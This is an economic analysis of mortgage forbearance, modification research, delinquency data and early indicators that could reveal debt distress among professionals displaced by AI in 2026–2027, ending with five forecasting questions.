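Part of the fall came from how lenders had to report paused loans. The CARES Act, the relief law Congress passed in March 2020, let borrowers with federally backed mortgages pause payments for up to a year if the pandemic had caused them hardship, and some were later allowed 18 months. If a borrower had been up to date before the pause, the lender had to keep reporting the loan as current. Erica Jiang, Amit Seru and colleagues estimate that more than 70 million people paused payments on loans worth $2.3 trillion between March 2020 and May 2021, and skipped $86 billion of payments.

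But record-keeping can't explain the fall in credit card debt. No law gave borrowers a right to pause card payments, yet balances fell by $76 billion in the second quarter of 2020, the steepest drop on record at the time. People who couldn't pay their bills would not have paid down their cards. Three rounds of government cheques came to about $800 billion, and with the extra $600 a week, unemployment benefits paid about three-quarters of eligible workers more than they had earned in their jobs. Closed restaurants and cancelled holidays also left households with less to spend money on.

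For the country as a whole, cash was therefore probably more important than the pause. The balance was different for high earners. If the product manager had lost her job in California at the start of April 2020, with her present mortgage, the relief in the first year would have been:

| Relief | Value in the first year | Repay it later? |
|---|---|---|
| First government cheque | $0 at her old salary, up to $1,200 later through her tax return | No |
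| Extra $600 a week for 17 weeks | $10,200 | No |
| Twelve months without mortgage, property tax and insurance payments | about $56,400 | Yes |

The pause was worth more than five times as much as the extra benefits, but she would have to repay all of it. The pause worked in 2020 because most people's income came back. About 78% of the unemployed in April 2020 said their layoff was temporary, and unemployment was below 7% by October. Nearly half of the borrowers who had a pause in April also made that month's payment anyway, using the pause as insurance.

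A displaced product manager has no employer waiting to recall her. House prices also rose quickly during the pandemic, so borrowers who couldn't resume payments could usually sell. The Federal Reserve's near-zero rates let others refinance below 3%. None of these conditions held in late 2026.

### Lower payments or smaller debts

After 2008 the US government had to choose between cutting distressed owners' monthly payments and cutting what they owed. Lower payments address defaults caused by a lack of cash, while smaller debts address defaults caused by negative equity. *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (Ganong and Noel, 2018) used two rules in HAMP, the federal mortgage modification programme, to test each remedy separately.

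The first test concerned underwater borrowers. HAMP offered two kinds of modification that lowered payments by the same amount for five years, but one also forgave part of the loan, $67,000 on average. Mortgage servicers chose between them using a government formula that estimated which would earn investors more. The chance of forgiveness jumped by 41 percentage points at the cutoff where the formula began to favour it. Borrowers just on either side of that cutoff were otherwise nearly alike, so which side they fell on was close to random.

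Borrowers just past the line got about $30,000 more forgiveness and defaulted just as often. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, the government spent $556,000 for each foreclosure it avoided. Borrowers' own spending rose by only about 0.3 cents for each dollar forgiven. Ganong and Noel attribute this to borrowers still owing more than their homes were worth, so they could not sell at a profit or borrow against the gain.

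The second test used HAMP's entry rule. The programme lowered housing payments to 31% of income for borrowers paying more than that, so someone at 32% got very little relief. Borrowers just under 31% did not qualify, but could get a private modification that cut payments by 18 percentage points more, mostly by extending the repayment period. The present value of what they owed over the life of the loan hardly changed. About 26% of them defaulted, compared with 32% of those just above 31%. Each 1% cut in the payment lowered defaults by about 1%.

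Ganong and Noel reach the same conclusions in a 2020 version of the study. They also calculate that a better design could have avoided 240,000 more defaults at no extra cost.

The finding applies to displaced professionals in that a lower payment helps someone who is short of cash. But HAMP required proof of income, so the results describe people who were earning something, and more than a quarter of borrowers defaulted even after the deeper cut. The results also provide little evidence about forgiving enough debt to let an owner sell when she owes more than her home is worth, though most professionals could already sell without such help.

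### A paused loan when pay returns at 60%

Suppose the product manager pauses her mortgage for a year and then finds a job at $108,000. She still owes about $600,000, plus $39,000 of unpaid interest and $10,900 that the servicer paid for property tax and insurance. The table shows her monthly principal and interest, as a share of gross pay, under different ways of handling the missed payments.

| Treatment | Monthly payment | If pay returns to $180,000 | If pay returns at $108,000 |
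|---|---|---|---|
| Repay everything over the next 12 months | $8,490 | 57% | 94% |
| Move missed payments to the end of the loan, without interest | $3,790 | 25% | 42% |
| Add them to the balance and spread it over 40 years | $3,800 | 25% | 42% |
| The same, with $132,000 set aside without interest | $3,030 | 20% | 34% |

Stretching the loan to 40 years just offsets the cost of the pause. Her payment falls only when the lender stops charging interest on a fifth of the balance. On her $108,000 income alone, with health insurance through her new job, she was about $1,900 a month short in the earlier budget. The terms in the last row of the table would reduce that shortfall to about $1,100. With a partner's $4,500 a month, she could keep the house on any of these terms except the first.

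The pause also reduces how far her home's value can fall before a sale no longer repays the loan. Before the pause, she could repay it after a 14% fall, allowing for selling costs of 7%. After it, she owes about $650,000 and could repay it after a fall of only about 7%. She has kept a year's payments in cash, but if she spent that money waiting for her old salary to return, she has lost half of that margin. A borrower who expects a permanent pay cut would do better to use a short pause to sell.

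Lenders can't easily tell which borrowers payment relief would help. Manuel Adelino, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that servicers lowered payments on only about 3% of seriously delinquent loans in the year after the borrowers fell behind. One reason was that some borrowers would have caught up without help, while others would have defaulted again even with it.

### Relief by type of loan in late 2026

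The right to a pandemic pause expired in 2023. What remains depends on who owns or guarantees the loan.

| Loan | Pause | Longer-term help |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | Usually up to 6 months, extendable to 12 | Up to six missed payments moved to the end of the loan, or a modification that aims to cut principal and interest by 20% |
| FHA | At the servicer's discretion, within FHA rules | A second, interest-free loan for the arrears, a term of up to 40 years, or both; since February 2026, normally one such option every two years |
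| VA | At the servicer's discretion, within VA rules | Modification; a 2025 law also authorised an interest-free loan for arrears |
| Jumbo | The bank decides | The bank decides; no standard programme |
| Non-QM | The servicer decides, within its contract with investors | Usually extra time or deferred payments, if investors would lose less than in a foreclosure |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's modification program would allow the change shown in the last row of the previous table. Someone with a $1.5 million jumbo loan would have to negotiate with the lender. Federal rules generally bar a servicer from starting foreclosure on a main home until the borrower is more than 120 days behind, and require it to consider a complete application for help. These rules cover most jumbo and non-QM loans, but they don't require the lender to offer relief. They also exclude home-equity lines and landlords'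 business loans.

A bank that keeps its jumbo loans at least bears the cost of foreclosing on them. Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig found that banks foreclosed on delinquent loans they held 13% to 32% less often than servicers foreclosed on comparable loans that had been packaged into bonds. But Adelino and colleagues found little difference in how often the two groups of borrowers got better terms. In 2020 lenders paused payments on many loans that the law did not cover, but Jiang, Seru and colleagues found that federal backing raised the forbearance rate by about a third for loans near the size limit.

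### Little room to refinance

Refinancing requires lower rates but no relief programme. The average 30-year mortgage rate was 7.21% in early December 2026, a full percentage point higher than a year before, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026). It had briefly fallen below 6% in late February, as Veiga (2026) noted in *Average 30-year US mortgage rate falls to 6.43%*, before the war with Iran raised oil prices and inflation.

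At 7.21%, a new $600,000 loan would cost the product manager about $4,080 a month, almost $290 more than she pays now. She would need a rate of about 4.5% to cut her payment by 20%, and a lender would have to be willing to approve her on her lower salary.

A weak job market might not bring rates down much. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate in September, and investors thought another rise in December was likely. Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Moderately Lower After Jobs Data* reported that mortgage rates fell by only 0.07 percentage points after the November jobs report showed that employers had cut jobs, and that the Fed was giving inflation more weight than jobs. 樊 reported that financial firms and other contacts the Fed surveyed for its November stability report named a further rise in long-term rates as a main risk.

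The neighbour with the 3% mortgage would lose the most by refinancing. Refinancing the $533,000 he owes would raise his monthly payment from $2,530 to about $3,620. A modification would suit him much better, because he could keep the 3% rate. Even after a year of paused payments, spreading the balance over 40 years would lower his monthly payment to about $2,000, the 20% cut that Fannie and Freddie aim for, without setting any of the debt aside.

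## Which early indicators to watch

If AI began to displace large numbers of indebted professionals, job data would change first, and mortgage records might take more than a year to follow. Suppose the employer of the product manager without a partner's income announces her layoff on 1 November 2026, and her job ends on 1 January 2027. She claims unemployment benefits in January, receives severance until the end of March, and then lives on savings. In the earlier budget, her savings run out by the end of August, so she misses the mortgage payment due on 1 September. She is 30 days late in October and 90 days late at the start of December. The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA), a lenders' trade group, publishes its year-end survey in mid-February, so she would first count there as seriously delinquent in February 2028, 15 months after the announcement. With a partner's pay, she would first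 count in May 2028.

### Layoff notices

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires American employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' written notice of a large layoff. Many state employment offices publish the notices, which name the employer and the site, so anyone can look up planned layoffs at, for example, software firms in San Jose.

Advance layoff notices are among the most thoroughly tested early indicators. *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2022) combines about 75,000 notices from 33 states into one national monthly series. It forecasts the unemployment rate month by month from 2008 to 2019, with and without that series, using roughly the data a forecaster would have had at the time. Adding the notices improved forecasts made more than two months ahead. The gains were modest, many passed only a loose test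 of statistical significance, and the period included only one recession. In 2020, when most employers gave almost no notice, the series still reduced the typical forecast error by 7% in one model and 2% in another.

A more recent signal came in July 2025, when the investment firm Apollo published a chart titled *WARN data points to a coming rise in unemployment*. Unemployment did rise, and by December 2025 it was the highest in four years, as McGeever noted in *US consumer delinquency glass is half full*. But no recession followed, and by November 2026 unemployment had fallen to 4.03%, the lowest since January 2025, according to Berger (2026) in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*.

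The notices also miss most layoffs. Krolikowski and Lunsford estimate that they cover about 2% of new unemployment claims. A cut is a mass layoff under federal law only if it removes at least 500 full-time workers from a site, or at least 50 who make up a third of the workforce. A software company that replaced 300 of the 1,200 people in one office with AI would not have to give federal notice, because it would be cutting only a quarter of the staff. Some states are stricter. New York requires 90 days' notice and covers smaller layoffs. The notices don't cover vacancies that firms decide not to fill, which seem to account for most of the damage to young workers so far.

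One large employer can also distort the total. On 1 January 2003, United Airlines filed two notices covering almost 20,000 workers around Chicago. Between 2014 and 2019, notices across the states in the study covered an average of about 270,000 workers a year.

### Claims, graduate unemployment and job postings

Unemployment claims record actual job losses, and states receive them weekly. But many people who qualify never claim, and the share who do changes over the business cycle. In 2020, fraud, duplicate claims and processing delays made the counts even less reliable. The California Policy Lab's tracker is the most useful source of claims data here because it sorts claims by the AI exposure of the claimant's previous occupation.

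The unemployment rate for graduates misses anyone who has stopped looking for work. The national rate, for example, fell in November 2026 while the labour force shrank, and Rainey reported that about a million people had left the labour force over the year. Berger doubts that the labour force is really shrinking, and his preferred measure, the share of people of prime working age who have a job, was unchanged at 80.7%. For professionals, the equivalent would be the share of graduates in work, which doesn't improve when people stop looking for jobs.

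Berger warns that the median duration of unemployment is misleading, so it may be a poor measure of whether displaced people recover. A fall in layoffs, for example, can raise the median even when nobody's search takes longer. Suppose six people have been out of work for 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 30 weeks. The median is 9 weeks. If firms had laid off fewer people recently and the two newest cases were missing, the median would be 15 weeks. When there is little hiring and little firing, it is safer to follow a fixed group of people, for example by counting how many of those who claimed benefits in January were still claiming in June.

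Job postings move earliest, and the job site Indeed publishes them by occupation with a delay of about a week. But they have been a poor predictor of employment. Indeed's postings for software developers fell by more than half from their 2022 peak, while the number of people working as coders kept growing by about 1% a year. Firms had posted far more jobs than usual during the pandemic boom, so the later drop in postings was weak evidence about people who already had jobs.

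The best-known unemployment rule for detecting recessions also failed recently. The economist Claudia Sahm found that a recession had begun whenever the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule fit every American recession since 1970, but it was triggered in the summer of 2024 without a recession.

### Savings and borrowing

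Displaced professionals living on savings would be hardest to detect, because nobody publishes household bank balances by occupation. In Citrini's memo, they withdraw money from retirement accounts during this stage. The usual measure is the rate of hardship withdrawals, which let people take money out of a workplace pension early for an urgent need. Vanguard, one of the largest managers of these plans, reported that 4.8% of savers took one in 2024, roughly twice the pre-pandemic rate.

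That series can miss laid-off workers, because people take hardship withdrawals from the plan of an employer they still work for. After a layoff, the product manager could cash out her old account, and that would not count as a hardship withdrawal. Her husband's withdrawal might count, if he kept his job and drew on his own plan to pay the mortgage. Congress has also made hardship withdrawals easier, and more employers now enrol staff automatically, which brings in people with little other savings. Both changes push the figure up without any job losses. Cash-outs by people who have left an employer would be a better indicator, if plan managers published them by salary and more often than once a year.

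Home-equity lines have better evidence behind them. In the 2000s they seemed to grow faster in places that lost jobs to Chinese imports, years before mortgage trouble appeared there, though the estimate was imprecise. The national total is much harder to interpret, because owners with 3% mortgages also use these lines to pay for renovations. The New York Fed publishes credit limits alongside balances, which helps to distinguish this borrowing from borrowing to replace lost pay. When limits and balances rise together, banks are opening lines for borrowers whose income they have just checked. If balances rose while limits stayed flat, owners would be drawing on lines they already had, as people without a salary would have to.

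Card balances are the noisiest of the three. The average was $6,678 per borrower in the third quarter of 2026, according to TransUnion figures that Bragg reported. Credit reports record statement balances, so they include balances that people pay off every month, and rising prices alone push the average up. A rise among people with the highest credit scores would be a stronger warning sign if the share paying only the minimum rose too. The Philadelphia Fed publishes that share quarterly for customers of large banks, but not by occupation.

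### Missed payments

Most people who miss one mortgage payment catch up. Those who have lost their income for good are less likely to, so the share of late loans that move to the next stage of delinquency should rise before serious delinquency does. The MBA survey allows a rough check for this. The table uses the survey's seasonally adjusted figures, which McBride and MBA NewsLink's *Mortgage Delinquencies Increase in the First Quarter of 2026, MBA Reports* give with quarter-to-quarter changes.

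| Quarter | 30 days late | 60 days late | 90 days or more | 60-day loans per 100 at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 2.12% | 0.76% | 1.11% | 36 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.07% | 0.92% | 1.27% | 44 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.24% | 0.78% | 1.42% | 35 |
| Q2 2026 | 2.21% | 0.73% | 1.43% | 33 |
| Q3 2026 | 2.25% | 0.74% | 1.43% | 33 |

If 20 displaced borrowers who could not catch up joined every 100 ordinary late payers, the last column would rise from 33 to about 44. It did reach 44 at the end of 2025 and fell back within a quarter, although the 90-day share rose in the same two quarters and has stayed up. But the increase over the year was mainly in government-backed loans. To serve as an alarm, this ratio would need to stay high for at least two quarters and rise on conventional loans, which have no FHA, VA or other direct government backing.

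Monthly data arrive sooner but produce more false alarms. The data company Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) put the national delinquency rate at 3.5% in May 2026, up 0.15 percentage points from April. *Delinquencies rose in May, but don't panic, ICE says* (McNamara, 2026) attributed the rise to May ending on a Sunday, since payments made over a final weekend are often recorded the following month. By July the rate had fallen to 3.39% (McNamara, 2026, *July delinquencies drop as ICE notes FHA performance pivot*).

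Short-term delinquencies also vary with the seasons. They usually dip in early spring, when tax refunds arrive, so a rise by June is normal. *Conforming short-term delinquencies spike in second quarter* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that the share of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans 30 to 59 days late rose by 0.13 percentage points in the second quarter. In the seasonally adjusted MBA survey, the 30-day delinquency rate for all loans fell slightly that quarter.

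Jumbo loans are the closest match to indebted professionals. The rating agency Fitch found that 1.09% of loans in prime mortgage bonds were at least 30 days late in February 2026, up 0.22 points in a year, according to MBA NewsLink's *Fitch*. The rate is low but rose by a quarter. The share at least 90 days late rose 0.15 points to 0.49%, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Non-QM Delinquencies Rise, Newer Vintages Show Deterioration*, so most of the increase was in loans that were far behind. Part of the rise may come from loans getting older, because defaults are rare in a loan's first year or two and many of these loans are recent. Banks keep most jumbo loans, so the bond figures cover only part of the market.

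Another rating agency, KBRA, publishes a monthly series, *U.S. RMBS Credit Indices*, that breaks down late payments on the loans behind mortgage bonds by stage of delinquency, with separate figures for prime and home-equity loans. In December 2025 every stage worsened in every sector. Because the deterioration was so widespread, it probably had more to do with the end of the year than with borrowers' occupations. As a baseline, KBRA (2026) studied more than 455,000 prime loans in bonds issued since 2010 and called their performance exceptionally strong, but those years did not include a long slump in professional pay.

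Looser lending can also raise delinquency, even if no one's job changes. *Is Household Financial Health Improving?* (Bhutta and Zeballos Doubinko, 2026) says that rising delinquency in 2022 and 2023 may have reflected easier lending standards. To account for this, analysts can compare loans of the same age and credit score from different years.

### Prices and lenders

Listings should rise before prices fall, because owners with equity will try to sell first. In Washington, listings jumped months before most of the departing federal staff left the payroll. The property site Realtor.com publishes listings data within days of the end of each month. A rise may only mean that the market is recovering from the pandemic shortage of homes, so it is useful to compare a city's listings with those of other cities.

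A fall of about 11% in house prices in exposed cities doesn't show that displaced owners are selling under pressure unless mortgage rates are steady or falling at the time. In the year to spring 2023, the Case-Shiller repeat-sale index fell by about 11% in San Francisco and slightly more in Seattle, at least as steep as the 11% and 9% falls in Citrini's memo for June 2028. Mortgage rates had more than doubled and some technology firms were cutting staff, but few owners defaulted.

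Bond investors might react sooner than house buyers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sell credit risk transfer securities, whose holders earn a spread above a safe short-term interest rate but lose money if enough mortgages in a chosen pool default. The spread should widen when investors expect defaults. These securities date from 2013 and have been through only one recession, in 2020. Spreads multiplied that March as investors sold almost everything, then mostly recovered within months because relief and rising house prices prevented the losses they feared. The pools also cover the whole country and exclude jumbo loans, so they are poorly suited to detecting trouble in San Jose. In late 2025 KBRA reported that spreads had been narrowing since 2022 and expected them to stay narrow or stable through 2026.

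Early tightening by lenders should show in the MBA's monthly index of how easy it is to get a mortgage. Jumbo loans accounted for most of the index's fall in August 2026. Even so, lenders were calling the jumbo market robust (Lee, 2026, *Lenders see robust jumbo market despite tightening credit*). Such an index can move when only a few lenders withdraw a product.

### The indicators in order

The readings below carry their dates, because some are old. The lag is the time from the end of the period to publication.

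| Indicator | Source and frequency | Lag | Reading | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings by occupation | Indeed, weekly | About a week | Software postings up 11% on the year, early 2026 | A hiring boom unwinding |
| WARN notices | States; national total monthly | About 2 weeks | Pointing to higher unemployment, July 2025 | One very large employer |
| Claims from exposed jobs | California Policy Lab, monthly | Several weeks | 49,800 in October 2026, slightly down | Seasonal layoffs; slower hiring |
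| Graduate unemployment | Bureau of Labor Statistics, monthly | About a week | 2.6% in October 2026 | Monthly noise; people who stop looking |
| Time out of work | Bureau of Labor Statistics, monthly | About a week | 2 million out for 27 weeks or more, October 2026 | Fewer new layoffs |
| Hardship withdrawals | Vanguard and other plan managers, yearly | Several months | 4.8% of savers in 2024 | Easier withdrawal rules |
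| Home-equity lines | New York Fed, quarterly | About 6 weeks | $481 billion, up $23 billion in Q3 2026 | Owners avoiding a refinance |
| Card balances by score | Credit bureaus, quarterly | About 6 weeks | $6,678 average for all borrowers, Q3 2026 | Higher prices |
| Jumbo loans 30 days late | KBRA and Fitch, monthly | About 2 weeks for KBRA | 1.09% in February 2026 | Ageing loans |
| Late payments in rich postcodes | New York Fed, occasional | About 6 weeks | Cards 4.4%, Q3 2026; mortgages low, Q4 2025 | Old debts that stay on file longer |
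| Movement from 30 to 60 to 90 days | MBA, quarterly; ICE, monthly | 7 weeks; 4 weeks | 2.25%, 0.74%, 1.43% in Q3 2026 | A month that ends on a weekend |
| Listings | Realtor.com, monthly | Days | Washington area up nearly 50% in two years to March 2026 | Recovery from a shortage |
| City house prices | Case-Shiller, monthly | About 2 months | San Francisco's last large fall was about 11%, to spring 2023 | Higher mortgage rates |
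| Credit risk transfer spreads | Bond dealers, daily | None | Narrow in late 2025 | A general sell-off |

Only the WARN series has had a forecasting test of the kind described above. Claims and unemployment have a long record in ordinary recessions. Postings, withdrawals and spreads each have a record of only one or two episodes, and they overstated the trouble in every episode with a clear outcome.

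### Why averages and credit scores lag

The serious delinquency rate on Fannie Mae's loans peaked at 5.59% in February 2010 and at 3.32% in August 2020, according to McBride's *Fannie and Freddie* (2026). Each peak came four months after national unemployment peaked. Three of those months follow from the definition of serious delinquency, which counts loans at least three payments behind. The delay should be longer for professionals, who start with more savings.

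National averages can also hide distress among a small group of borrowers. In household surveys after 2008, about 10% of unemployed mortgage borrowers and 3% of other borrowers were delinquent. At those rates, if AI displaced 1% of American mortgage borrowers, about half a million households, national delinquency would rise by 0.07 percentage points. Calendar effects alone moved ICE's monthly figure by twice that much in May 2026.

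Averages can also combine unrelated movements. Marina Walsh, the MBA's head of industry analysis, said in November 2026 that the delinquency rate tracks unemployment closely. That is true over long periods, but over the year to September delinquency rose 0.43 percentage points to 4.42% while unemployment fell over roughly the same months. In the second quarter, the share of all household debt that was seriously late fell from 3.4% to 3.3%, while more mortgage debt became seriously late, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Serious Delinquencies Edge Lower While Mortgage Transitions Rise* (2026).

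Anderson and Kogler advise mortgage investors to follow unemployment, labour force participation and the mix of occupations in each city, because these change before delinquency rates do. They cite Detroit, where the long decline of car-making hurt the local housing market while national house prices were rising.

Credit scores, which don't include employment or income, also lag. In the timeline above, the product manager's score would probably be unchanged in January, slip in the summer if she ran up her card balances, and fall sharply only in October, when her lender first reported a missed payment. The bank with her current account could see in January that her salary had stopped, but banks publish research from such data only occasionally.

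### Telling an AI shock from other trouble

The distribution of missed payments across people, jobs and places can narrow down their cause, especially in the first months, but no single data series can identify it.

| | AI displacement | Ordinary recession | Strain on low earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment by education | Graduates' rate rises towards everyone else's | Gap between them widens | Little change |
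| Occupations | Software, law, accounting and administration, at profitable firms too | Building, factories, shops and restaurants | No clear pattern |
| Places | San Jose, San Francisco, Seattle, New York, Washington | Wherever building and manufacturing are concentrated | Poorer postcodes everywhere |
| Late payers | People with long, clean records | All groups, the poorest most | Low scores and recent borrowers |
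| Loans | Cards and home-equity lines, then jumbo and conventional mortgages | All types | FHA and VA mortgages, cards, car loans |

One early indicator is the gap between the unemployment rates of college graduates and people aged 25 and over without a high school diploma. In October 2009, the rates were roughly 5% and 15%. In August 2026, the rate for people without a diploma was 4.7%, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, and in October the graduate rate was 2.6%. The gap would widen quickly in an ordinary recession. If AI were displacing graduates, it would shrink because the graduate rate was rising.

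Mortgage data from late 2026 fit the last column of the table. Over the year to September, the delinquency rate rose by 0.96 percentage points on FHA loans, 0.50 on VA loans and 0.11 on conventional loans. The five states with the largest quarterly increases were Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana, Arkansas and Kentucky, none of which is a centre of exposed professional work. *FHA drives rise in mortgage delinquencies above pre-pandemic levels* (Sexton, 2026) quotes Satyan Merchant of TransUnion, who doubted that anyone was raising an alarm. Walsh mentioned the end of pandemic-era mortgage relief and wages growing more slowly than prices. A New York Fed (2026) presentation showed New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, which have many exposed office jobs, doing better than the nation on credit cards and car loans but worse on student loans.

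The rise in late payments on prime jumbo bonds is the only reading that does not match the others. It is too small to support much of a conclusion, and it is older than the rest.

Other shocks can produce the same signs as AI displacement. The federal job cuts hit graduates in an exposed city, and Maryland's mortgage delinquency rate rose 0.87 points in the last quarter of 2025, one of the five largest increases of any state. Many federal staff left the payroll that quarter, and a 43-day government shutdown delayed pay for others. Maryland was not among the top five in the third quarter of 2026. An AI shock should appear in several exposed cities with different employers, so trouble in only one suggests a local cause.

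A collapse in AI investment would be harder to distinguish from displacement, because both would hit San Jose and San Francisco. Profits are the best clue. Displacement would bring layoffs across unrelated industries, at companies whose profits were holding up or rising. In a bust, the companies cutting staff would be short of money and their suppliers would suffer too, but law firms in Chicago would have no new reason to lay people off.

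The pattern would also fade as the engineers spent less and waiters and builders lost their jobs as a result. The figures would then start to look like those from any other recession. Researchers might have less than a year to recognise the difference.

### Five questions to forecast

Based on trends through late 2026, the answer to each of these questions is probably no. The first two are about jobs, which should change first. The last two are about payments and prices, which could take a year or more to follow, so a no on those in 2027 would not rule out later trouble.

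1. Will the unemployment rate for graduates aged 25 and over average at least 3%, and within 0.4 points of the rate for everyone in that age group, from April to June 2027? The source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which will publish the June figures on 2 July 2027, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026). The gap was 0.8 points in October 2026 and nearly four points in late 2009, so halving it would be the opposite of what happens in a recession. The 3% floor rules out a gap that closes because everyone else is doing better. Averaging three months matters because the rates are rounded to a tenth and often move by that much for no reason.

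2. Will the California Policy Lab count at least 65,000 unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations in October 2027, while claims from other occupations rise by less than 10% over the year? The October 2026 figure was about 49,800, so the threshold is an increase of roughly 30%. Comparing October with October removes the seasonal pattern, and the second condition excludes a general slump. Graduates' claims in exposed jobs rose by about 70% in 2022–23, when technology firms reversed their pandemic hiring, but a threshold that high would catch a new shock late. The answer should be available by the end of December 2027.

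3. Will balances on home-equity lines reach $600 billion by the end of September 2027? The New York Fed should publish the figure in November 2027. Balances were $481 billion a year earlier, so they would have to grow by almost $30 billion a quarter, well above the $23 billion of the third quarter of 2026. If credit limits grew as fast, a yes would mostly mean that employed owners were borrowing more.

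4. Will the MBA's delinquency rate for conventional mortgages reach 3.1% in the third quarter of 2027? The survey should come out in mid-November 2027. The rate was 2.73% a year earlier and had stayed between 2.62% and 2.89% for five quarters, so 3.1% is outside the range that ordinary noise has produced. By the survey rates used above, a rise of 0.37 points would need about one conventional borrower in twenty to lose a job. That is only a rough guide, since the MBA counts people who are one payment behind and the household surveys counted two.

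5. Will the Case-Shiller index for San Francisco fall by 12% or more over the year to September 2027? The index should come out on 30 November 2027. The threshold is slightly beyond the fall of 2023, which led to few defaults, and just short of the 14% at which the product manager could no longer repay her mortgage by selling. Mortgage rates were 7.21% in early December 2026. If they are much higher when the answer arrives, a fall of that size would again say more about the cost of borrowing than about who had lost their job.
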